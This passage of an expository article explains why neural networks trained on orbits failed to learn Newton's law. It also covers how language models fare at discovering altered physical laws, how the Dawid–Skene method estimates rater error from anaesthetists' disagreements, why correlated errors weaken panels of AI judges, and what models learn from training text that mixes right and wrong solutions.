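where *m*ₖ is the *k*th copy and the sum runs over all 100. A score of zero means that every copy treated the two inputs alike. The researchers did not mark individual predictions right or wrong, because a hundred examples can leave several reasonable ways to continue. Instead they compared the scores with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state.

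The network's scores matched the oracle's poorly. The network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### The forces it predicted

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the network had learned Newton's law. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system and gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the positions. Its predictions for the remaining positions were poor, and the predicted forces often did not point towards the Sun.

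The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of simulated systems. Newton's formula for this force is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not contain the distance, and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁).

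The search has to return some formula even when no simple one fits, so a formula containing the cosine of a cosine does not mean that the network was calculating one. The changing results mainly show that the network's predictions followed no simple law. The oracle estimated each force from the two most similar known states, and the search recovered Newton's law from its estimates all five times. The examples therefore contained enough information for a learner that described them in the right terms.

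A planet's mass barely affects its orbit. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to account for distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their masses can be inferred from their motion. This network also did badly on the probe, and the search returned *F* ∝ *m*₁*e*⁻ʳ.

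The simulation helps to explain the failure, because its planets did not pull on each other. Kepler's ellipses were therefore exactly right for every system in the training data, and a network could ignore forces without making worse predictions. Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks trained on moves from the board game Othello. A network fine-tuned to draw the current board often drew it wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. The network had kept little beyond what it needed to predict the next move.

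### Seven thousand unrelated bins

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure, beginning with the bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random at first. Neighbouring bins therefore start out no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which ones are close together.

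The network had learned the bins' positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa's group had released and used a linear probe to look for a weighted sum of its internal numbers that gave each bin's true position. The best one had an *R*² of about 0.86, even after 20 billion tokens of training. When they plotted a circular orbit using the network's own map, the orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Newton's law requires the distance between two bodies, which is hard to calculate from such a map.

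To see how the map depends on the number of bins, they trained small networks on points moving back and forth along a line. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the map's error was approximately

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *V*¹·³³ / *D*¹·¹⁵.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. In larger experiments, extra data helped less and less, while cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 helped a great deal. But fewer bins make the predictions coarser. If 128 bins covered the 100 AU of the original study, each would be wider than the distance from the Sun to Venus.

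The other solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions are similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that grow as the network predicts a long path, because it has to use each prediction as input for the next one. After a while the simulated planet often fell into the Sun or flew off into space.

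They corrected this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which trained the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary coordinates did better than the best networks that used bins, regardless of the amount of training data. Without noise, the networks that used coordinates could do worse when there was a lot of data, which would explain the earlier result.

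### Two positions or a hundred

These changes improved the network's predictions and gave it a good map of space, but it still did not represent forces accurately. The last change was to the context window, the number of past positions the network can use. Liu and colleagues compared a window of 100 positions with one of two.

Two are enough in Newton's theory. If **r** is a planet's position relative to the Sun and Δ*t* a short time step, then

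**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*)/*r*³ · Δ*t*²,

where *M* is the Sun's mass and *G* a constant. The first two terms give the place the planet would reach if it kept going in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the Sun's pull. A network that sees only two positions has to work out something like this last term to predict the next position well.

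A network with a longer window has an alternative. Three positions are enough to fix an ellipse if the Sun's place is known, and a hundred allow a very accurate fit. The network can then find the ellipse and continue along it without calculating any force. Linear probes of the two networks fitted this explanation:

| Context window | Force (*R*²) | Size and shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
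| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the long window represented the force less accurately, but it made better predictions, especially further ahead, because averaging over many positions reduces the effect of noise.

Liu and colleagues did not show that the network had found Newton's law. Every star in their simulation had the same mass, so the network could not learn how the force depends on the star's mass. A linear probe can also detect only what researchers already know to look for, and it does not produce an equation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network's knowledge of force is only implicit. Vafa and colleagues had set a harder test, in which the network had to use the right quantities when it learned a new task.

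### Bad design or missing knowledge

The repair could mean that the original failure was an accident of design. Liu and colleagues used the same general type of network and did not build in the law of gravity. The first two changes support this reading because they also improved predictions, so an engineer who knew no physics could have found them by trying different settings and keeping the ones that gave the best predictions.

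The short window is different, because the same engineer would have rejected it for making predictions worse. Liu and colleagues tried it because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions. Humans had supplied the assumption that made the force easy to find. The assumption that the near future depends on the present rather than on a long history is fairly general, and it may be useful well beyond astronomy. But a machine investigating an unknown law would need some reason to adopt it other than prediction scores on familiar data.

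One such reason could be success under new conditions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data. A test might add a second large planet, whose pull would bend the first planet's path away from its ellipse. If the short-window network predicted that path more accurately, accuracy would favour it after all, but only because someone had chosen a case where the two methods give different predictions.

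A later experiment suggests that adding physics does not fully solve the problem either. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins but tried several ways of building physical structure into the training. They fine-tuned each network on 25 known forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions agree. The average rose from 0.337 for the plain network to 0.544 for the best version, which used positions relative to the star and an extra training signal about how each body moves. That still corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees. These figures come from a single training run of each network. The version that predicted forces best did not make the best forecasts under ordinary conditions.

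Vafa and colleagues mention that Lemos and colleagues had more success, recovering Newton's law of gravity from orbital data. The Lemos network had Newton's laws of motion built into it, so it only had to find the force.

### Language models in worlds with altered physics

These orbit networks are small, and researchers trained them from scratch only on positions. Today's frontier systems are trained on physics textbooks and can write and run programs. The orbit networks' failure is evidence about what a network learns from prediction alone, but it does not show that a current language model would fail at the same task.

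Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path in five solar systems, with the strength of the force at 10 of 450 positions, and asked for the missing values without saying that the values were forces. Most answers were poor. The models' training text must have contained Newton's law many times, but they did not reliably apply it when nobody told them it was relevant.

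A language model that correctly states Newton's law may only be remembering it, so newer tests change the laws of physics. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes one such test, NewtonBench, built by Zheng and colleagues, which has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. The model chooses experiments in a simulated world and has to find an altered version of a familiar equation. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses NewtonBench and scores separately whether the model's equation is equivalent to the true one and how well it predicts 5,000 new cases. A wrong equation can score well on prediction if it happens to fit the range of the test.

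In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that leading models solved about 30 per cent of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that a little measurement noise halved their performance. Their own test has 22 worlds with stranger physics, such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. The model releases test particles, watches where they go, then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. The model passes if its prediction error is below 10 per cent and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

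| Model | Passed at first attempt | Passed within five attempts | Prediction error | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.002 | 0.59 |

GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately but passed fewer worlds. The two models' explanation scores each have an uncertainty of 0.03 and are too close to show which model explained better. After four rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on a law early and then adjusting its numbers. Asaph Hall did much the same when he changed the power in Newton's law of gravity to fit Mercury's orbit.

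Wiemann and colleagues told the models that the laws might be unfamiliar, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave no such warning in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They placed 12 newer models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. The researchers had altered one law in 14 versions of the room. To count as a discovery, a report had to identify the whole altered law and support it with experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7 per cent of its attempts, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6 per cent.

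Some failed attempts were partly successful. In one room, GPT-6 Astra showed that two red balls attracted each other but did not establish how the attraction changed with distance. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7 per cent of its attempts, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support. Another language model judged all the reports, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement.

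GPT-6 Astra's best work included a kind of test that the orbit networks were never given. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each was changing to the other colour regardless of what it hit. Both explanations fitted everything seen so far. GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide, and they stayed red, which ruled out the second explanation.

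Yang and colleagues also included a room with ordinary physics. The judge rejected 36 per cent of the 12 models' reports on this room, because they claimed an altered law that did not exist or explained ordinary events without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. But the ball was already moving before each push, and may have been moving faster before the push on the tile. None of the rejected reports came from GPT-6 Astra.

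## Doctors who disagree about the same patients

Researchers could check every answer about the simulated solar systems and rooms because they had written the laws themselves. They have no such way to check who is right when several doctors read the same notes and disagree about how fit a patient is for surgery. Even the operation's outcome does not settle it, since some frail patients do well and some healthy ones do not.

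Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, described a method that can still estimate which doctors are making mistakes, using only their ratings. Their data came from five anaesthetists, who used a standard form to rate, on a four-point scale, the health of 45 patients before surgery. The first anaesthetist rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings. All seven agreed for only 16 patients, and the first anaesthetist's three ratings differed for 13.

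### One good doctor against several weaker ones

The problem is easier if we already know how accurate each doctor is. Suppose three doctors answer a yes-or-no question. Before they answer, yes and no seem equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. One doctor, who is right 90 per cent of the time, says yes. The other two, who are each right 60 per cent of the time, say no.

Each opinion multiplies the odds for yes by a ratio, which is the chance of hearing that opinion if yes is correct divided by the chance of hearing it if no is correct. For the good doctor's yes, this is 0.9/0.1 = 9. For each weaker doctor's no, it is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The odds become

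9 × (2/3)² = 4,

so the lone doctor is right with probability 0.8, although a majority vote would go the other way.

Enough weaker doctors can outweigh the good one, but only if their errors are independent, meaning that one doctor's mistake does not make another's more likely. If they all repeat what one colleague told them, they count as a single opinion.

| Doctors who say no | Odds for yes if their errors are independent | Odds for yes if all copied one source |
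|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 6 |

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that a majority of independent voters can be much more reliable than any one of them. If each of *M* voters (an odd number) is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability Σ [*M*!/(*k*!(*M* − *k*)!)] *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, where *k* runs from (*M* + 1)/2 to *M*. For *p* = 0.6, this gives 0.65 for three voters and about 0.98 for 101. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original theorem assumes that the voters are equally competent, better than chance and independent, and that they choose between exactly two options.

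### Finding the error rates without the answers

Dawid and Skene didn't know how accurate their anaesthetists were, but how often doctors agree with each other gives information about their accuracy. In the example above, the good doctor would agree with each weaker colleague in 58 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and the two weaker doctors would agree with each other in 52 per cent.

Someone who knew only these percentages could work backwards. Let *m*₁₂ be the share of cases in which doctors 1 and 2 agree minus the share in which they disagree, and let *p*₁ be the first doctor's accuracy. If errors are independent, and equally likely whether the right answer is yes or no, then *m*₁₂ = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1). The same holds for the other pairs, so

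(2*p*₁ − 1)² = *m*₁₂*m*₁₃/*m*₂₃ = (0.16 × 0.16)/0.04 = 0.64.

This gives 2*p*₁ − 1 = 0.8 and *p*₁ = 0.9, which is the good doctor's true accuracy.

With more raters and more categories, an algorithm has to search for the error rates that best explain the ratings. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used Dawid and Skene's method to label video clips of people as bored, confused, engaged or frustrated, describes steps that amount to the following for patients:

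1. Guess each patient's true class, for example by taking the most common rating.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and work out how often each rater gives each rating to patients of each class.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the true class of each patient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step is the odds calculation again, extended to several classes. If π*ₖ* is the share of patients in class *k*, and θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *y*) is the chance that rater *j* gives rating *y* to a patient in class *k*, then the probability that a patient belongs to class *k* is proportional to

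π*ₖ* × θ₁(*k*, *y*₁) × θ₂(*k*, *y*₂) × …

A patient with a 70 per cent probability of being in class 2 counts as 0.7 of a class 2 patient in the next round. Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM.

Each rater gets a whole table of error rates because doctors make different kinds of mistakes. Skene later co-wrote *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), which estimated the fitness of 200 patients from the judgements of ten anaesthetists and placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism. A doctor who always rates patients one class too ill is wrong every time, but anyone who knows the habit can correct for it.

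The method does well in some tests where people know the answers but withhold them from the algorithm. PyMC3's *The Dawid-Skene model with priors*, a tutorial for a statistics program, uses 500 items in four categories, with one strong rater and four much weaker ones. A majority vote classified 464 correctly, and a version of Dawid and Skene's method got 479 right. *BayesPath* (2026) adapted the method to an AI that identifies human tissue on microscope slides, treating its readings of different views of the same slide as separate ratings. The method's estimates showed the AI's main mistakes, such as labeling heart as muscle, and a comparison with the true labels confirmed them.

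### The second patient

EM may not find the error rates that best fit the data, although Dawid and Skene called it a "slow but sure way" of doing so. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022), which applied the method to programs that detect seizures in newborn babies, notes that EM finds a local maximum, which is better than any nearby solution but may not be the best overall.

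The best-fitting solution can also be misleading when there is little data. The second of the 45 patients received five ratings of 3 and two of 4. Dawid and Skene put this patient in class 4, against the majority. *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) reanalysed the same ratings and put the patient in class 3 with probability 0.97.

The second anaesthetist's ratings help to explain the difference. In the 1979 solution, this anaesthetist gave a 3 to all five patients in class 3 and a 4 to all three in class 4. The estimated chance of this rater giving a 4 to a class 3 patient is therefore zero, so a single 4 from this person rules out class 3, whatever anyone else wrote. But eight patients are far too few to show that a doctor never makes that mistake. Pullin and colleagues started from a weak assumption that all raters are fairly accurate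 but fallible. This is equivalent to adding about eight imaginary ratings for each class, 60 per cent of them correct, and it keeps every estimated error rate above zero.

The two analyses agree on 41 of the 45 patients. Pullin and colleagues found almost no uncertainty about 40 of them, but they assumed that the raters were better than chance overall, that the raters' errors were independent, and that every patient had one true class.

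### Majorities that mislead the algorithm

The calculation with three doctors shows why the first assumption is necessary. The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, which would make the good doctor right 10 per cent of the time and the other two 40 per cent. With these accuracies, the three would agree with each other exactly as often as before. The statistician can't distinguish the two possibilities by collecting more ratings, so has to assume that the raters are mostly right. If most doctors in a hospital have learned an outdated rule about a condition, the algorithm will probably treat their answers as correct and assign the highest error rates to the few who know better.

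Copying can mislead the algorithm even when every rater is better than chance. For example, five raters might answer yes-or-no questions. Three always give the same answer because they learned from the same book, and they are right 60 per cent of the time. The other two judge independently and are right 80 per cent of the time. The three always form a majority, so the algorithm's first guess is always their answer. It therefore estimates that they are 100 per cent accurate and that the two better raters are 56 per cent accurate, because that is how often those two agree with the majority. Later rounds cannot change these estimates.

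In a milder case from the anaesthetists' data, the first anaesthetist gave the twelfth patient a 2 on all three occasions, while the other four gave 3, 3, 4 and 3. Pullin and colleagues estimate an 87 per cent probability that this patient belongs in class 2. Their model counts the three 2s as separate evidence, but a doctor who misjudges a form once is likely to misjudge it in the same way a month later. Wilson and colleagues also found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with each other, but agreement alone does not show whether the doctors in a cluster are all good or share a habit.

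### Patients with no single right answer

Sometimes doctors disagree because the scale they use is vague. *ASA physical status classifications* studied how consistently anaesthetists used the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale of fitness for surgery. The anaesthetists gave four of its patients a wide range of ratings, and disagreed about the importance of age, obesity, anaemia and previous heart attacks. Two doctors might agree on everything about an overweight patient's health and still choose different classes because they understand the scale differently, which makes their dispute partly verbal in Chalmers's sense.

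Doctors still disagree about the same patients. In *Inter-rater variability for the American Society of Anesthesiologists classification*, 1,283 anaesthetists and surgeons from 55 countries rated eight written cases between November 2022 and April 2023. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, where 0 means people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. Over 80 per cent of respondents would take the underlying disease, such as cancer, into account, so some of the disagreement may come from different rules for using the classification.

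Dawid and Skene's model treats all such disagreement as error, and it can give a near-certain answer in a borderline case. Suppose 100 raters, each right 80 per cent of the time, split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question. Each vote changes the odds by a factor of 4, so the majority's 20 extra votes give odds of 4²⁰, about a trillion to one, in favour of its answer. But on a question with a clear answer these raters should split about 80 to 20, so a 60 to 40 split suggests that the case is unusual. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the model to allow for this, with separate numbers for how difficult each item is, how well it distinguishes good raters from poor ones and how easy it is to guess.

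That helps when a question is hard but has an answer. When two classes are equally defensible, it is useful to report that doctors disagree and why, and a judge asked to name one class should abstain.

### Language models that make the same mistake

The same calculations apply when the raters are language models. Developers often use panels of models to judge answers, including the arguments in debates between AIs, and hope that different companies' models will correct each other's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

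| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more mistakes. But two Helm models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8 per cent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company and design.

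Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met may fall for the same trick question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this, and suggest that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to right. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models appear to share errors, since good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. A shared mistake is equally harmful to someone relying on a panel's vote, whether it comes from a trick question or from consistent errors in the training text.

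Newer studies find the same problem in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. The study attributes this to shared errors, but another possible cause is that a simple vote gives the weakest model as much influence as the strongest. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and the study concludes that the group "knows" the answer. That figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because if each question had four options, 15 people guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

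*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Unexpected events make some correlation unavoidable for both models and people.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite of what Kim and colleagues did. It scored how far models' responses deviated from what 62 tasks required. These deviations correlated at only 0.12 between the two best models, Claude and Gemini, but at an average of 0.90 among the weaker models. However, 62 tasks are few compared with the thousands of questions Kim and colleagues used. How much two models' errors correlate may depend heavily on the task.

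### The value of a panel's vote

A standard formula converts these correlations into a number of independent judges. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much evidence as

*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because *n* can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that its panel of ten judges was worth 3.51, and found that differences in model family, prompt style or training did not eliminate the shared errors.

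These averages don't show the most dangerous cases, in which every judge is wrong. All nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. In about half of the mistakes on those 51 items, the judges saw a contradiction where the answer key had none.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves that a larger panel cannot fix mistakes of this kind. Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time on nine-tenths of questions, but only 30 per cent on the remaining tenth, which are misleading. As the panel grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones, so its overall error rate approaches 10 per cent.

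Panels can still be worth using. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers, all built on the same AI model, to identify types of speakers at city council meetings. Each classifier received different examples or context, and 24 to 30 per cent of its errors were made by it alone. Their majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any single classifier.

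Giving more accurate models more weight, as Dawid and Skene's method does, can improve a panel's verdicts. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates the reliability of language models without an answer key. Its combined verdicts were right about 72 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent when it sampled the models repeatedly. But such methods can wrongly rate models as reliable when they share mistakes, as happened with the three copiers.

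To find shared mistakes, someone has to test the panel on questions whose answers are known from another source. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the measured errors of 28 language models on four tasks to choose how many votes a panel should require. For example, a bare majority may be too few if accepting faulty software does much more harm than rejecting good software. The right number also depends on how often the models are wrong on the same questions.

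## Language models trained on contradictory answers

Dawid and Skene's method can find an unreliable doctor because each rating is labeled with the doctor who gave it. A language model in training usually has no such labels for its sources, even when two web pages give different answers to the same equation.

As in the wine example, the best prediction matches the proportions in the text, so a model trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions should split its probability evenly between them. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models do this and whether the result depends on what the wrong solutions have in common. The preprint first appeared in March 2026, and Krestnikov revised it heavily after finding a flaw in the original measure.

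### The same problem solved twice

Krestnikov wrote a program that generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. The training text contained each problem once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. One problem was to simplify 3 × (2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, which gives 2*x* + 15.

In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained scattered errors, which followed no common rule. The program changed a step at random and might give 2*x* + 11. In another version the errors were coherent, so every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. One such rule was *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which gives 2*x* + 5 instead. A pupil who believed this rule would give many wrong answers that were consistent with one another.

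Krestnikov expected scattered errors and coherent ones to have different effects because prediction is closely related to compression, or storing text in less space. Text that a model predicts with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store, so predictable text takes less space. A model can store the correct rule once and use it for every problem, but it has to store scattered errors one at a time. A coherent false rule is as short as the true one. Training might therefore favour the truth over scattered errors but not over coherent ones.

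### A misleading comparison

The original test compared the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to a single wrong one. The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), gave the correct solution the higher probability in 85 per cent of pairs when the errors were scattered, but in only 51 per cent when they were coherent. This looked like strong support for the prediction.

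But a model with no preference for the truth could produce much the same result. Suppose it copies the frequencies in the text, giving the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and dividing the rest equally among ten possible errors. Each error gets 5 per cent, so the correct answer is ten times as likely as any one error. If all the errors follow one rule, the only wrong answer also gets 50 per cent, and the two are equally likely.

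The revised paper compares the correct answer with all the errors together. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of the correct answer and *P*(*eᵢ*) the probability of the *i*th error that the program could have made, the correct answer's share is

*P*(*c*) / [*P*(*c*) + Σ *P*(*eᵢ*)].

In the example with ten errors, this is 50/(50 + 10 × 5), or 50 per cent. A share of 50 per cent means that the model only copies frequencies, and a higher share means that it gives the truth more weight than the text does. A program had generated the errors, so Krestnikov could list every possible one and calculate the sum, which nobody can do for ordinary writing.

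### The correct answer's share

The table gives both measures for models trained on scattered errors.

| Parameters | Pairs in which the correct answer won | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

Only the largest model gave the truth extra weight, and the gain was nine percentage points, not the 37 that the pairs suggest. At that size, the share was almost the same, 59.4 per cent, with a second set of texts in which each problem appeared with a right or a wrong solution but not both.

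A model that has not learned to do the calculation spreads its probability over many wrong answers, whatever its training text was like, so the small models' low shares do not show a bias towards errors. In a related test on text with no errors, the correct answer should have had a share of 100 per cent, but it had 99.7 per cent in the 86-million-parameter model and only 64.1 per cent in the smallest.

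When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, models of every size gave the correct solution a higher probability than the coherent error in between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent of comparisons. Length matters because the false rules tended to produce slightly shorter solutions, and models usually give shorter texts a higher probability. The first version of the paper reported that the smallest models gave higher probabilities to coherent errors than to correct solutions, but this was mostly due to the difference in length.

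A similar experiment used 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In half of the training text, a program replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The trained models favoured the true version of a new paragraph over the altered one in 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. The comparison is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

### The most probable answer

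Someone who asks a language model a question usually sees one answer, not the probabilities, so scattered errors are less harmful than the shares suggest. In the example with ten errors, the wrong answers have half the probability in total, but a program that always gives the most probable answer will give the correct one.

Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions to 500 problems by choosing the most probable text at each step. At 86 million parameters, models trained on scattered errors got 52.8 per cent right, and those trained on coherent errors got 35.5 per cent. The difference was largest for factoring, at 70.4 per cent against 38.3 per cent. None of the models solved any multi-step arithmetic problems.

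*Transcendence* (2024) describes the same effect in chess. The researchers trained a model on games by players below a chosen rating, and it could play better than any of them when it strongly favoured its most probable moves. This works like a majority vote, in which one player's blunder is outvoted by other players' better moves. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that the players' errors must be uncorrelated, as with doctors' votes.

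### Correct answers in the minority

Many true claims are less common than the errors that compete with them. Krestnikov tested this case by increasing the number of scattered errors for each correct solution. If a model copied the frequencies in its training text, it would give the correct answer a share of 1/(*K* + 1), where *K* is the number of wrong solutions to each problem in the text. The measured shares come from two training runs at 86 million parameters.

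| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share if the model copies frequencies | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The share in the top row is below 59.0 per cent because these tests included some problems that the main test excluded. Where four out of five solutions were wrong, the correct answer still had 36.1 per cent of the probability, or 31.4 per cent when solutions had equal lengths. The wrong answers together had almost two-thirds, but each problem had about eight of them on average, so a typical wrong answer had only about 8 per cent. The correct answer could therefore easily be the most probable one, even though most of the text contradicted it.

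Coherent errors had the opposite effect when they were in the majority. When they made up 60 per cent of the solutions, the smallest models preferred the false answer in 72 per cent of pairs. At 80 per cent, they did so in 90 per cent of pairs. A model that exactly reproduced the 60 per cent frequency would assign the false answer a probability of 60 per cent in every pair, and so would prefer it every time. The figures therefore do not mean that the models exaggerated the majority.

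Munn and colleagues imagine a library from before 1500. It resembles this case because its books on the heavens mostly followed a single system rather than containing unrelated mistakes.

### Errors that the model can predict

The revised measure also removed most of the support for the compression explanation. In one experiment, Krestnikov used several false rules and chose between them at random for each problem. This should make the errors harder to compress, because the model has to store which rule applies where. Going from one rule to two raised the correct answer's win rate in paired comparisons from 47 to 78 per cent. But with two rules, a model that simply copies frequencies gives the correct answer 50 per cent and each false answer 25, so the correct answer wins even if the model has no preference for it. The correct answer's share did not rise as rules were added. It was 47.9 per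 cent with one rule, 47.8 with two and 38.7 with ten.

Another experiment used false rules with 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers for the model to memorise. If longer rules were at a disadvantage, the correct answer's share should have risen with the length of the rule, but at 86 million parameters the shares were 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth depends on how long a description the false system needs. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the preference appears at every model size and that coherent errors do better than the truth. The revised paper still has "compression" in its title, but it treats compression, which the experiments did not measure, as one interpretation of the results.

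The 55.6 per cent is also an exception to the main finding. The rule with one number to memorise was a single, consistent false rule, yet models of every size gave the truth extra weight against it. This rule differed in kind from the others, and Krestnikov does not know which of its properties caused the exception. Coherent errors can survive training, but these results do not show that they always do.

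A later experiment suggests that it matters whether the model can predict which error will appear. The wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct answer plus a number from a fixed list of ten. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which number to add. If a last digit of 7 meant adding 3, for example, the wrong answer to 6 × 7 would always be 45. Krestnikov calls this a learnable selector, because a model can learn how the digit determines the error. Other versions used harder selectors. The set of possible errors, about 17 per problem, is the same in every row below except the one for a single false rule.

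| How the program chose the wrong answer | Share, 474 million parameters | Share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not tested |
| By a sum of all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |

The sum of all the numbers determines the error as strictly as the last digit does, but the models never learned to use it, and the result was the same as for random errors. Whether errors are coherent may therefore depend on the learner as well as on the errors. A larger model could learn a tradition's strict but obscure rules even if a smaller model could not distinguish them from noise.

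The share of 43.4 per cent is harder to interpret. It could mean that the model had shifted towards the false system, or only that it gave the right answer less probability and spread the difference over errors that never appeared in the text. When compared only with the false answer that the selector would have picked, the correct answer still had 65.1 per cent. Krestnikov had deleted the trained models, so could not check which explanation was right. The versions with random and learnable errors also used different problems, and one set may have been easier to learn.

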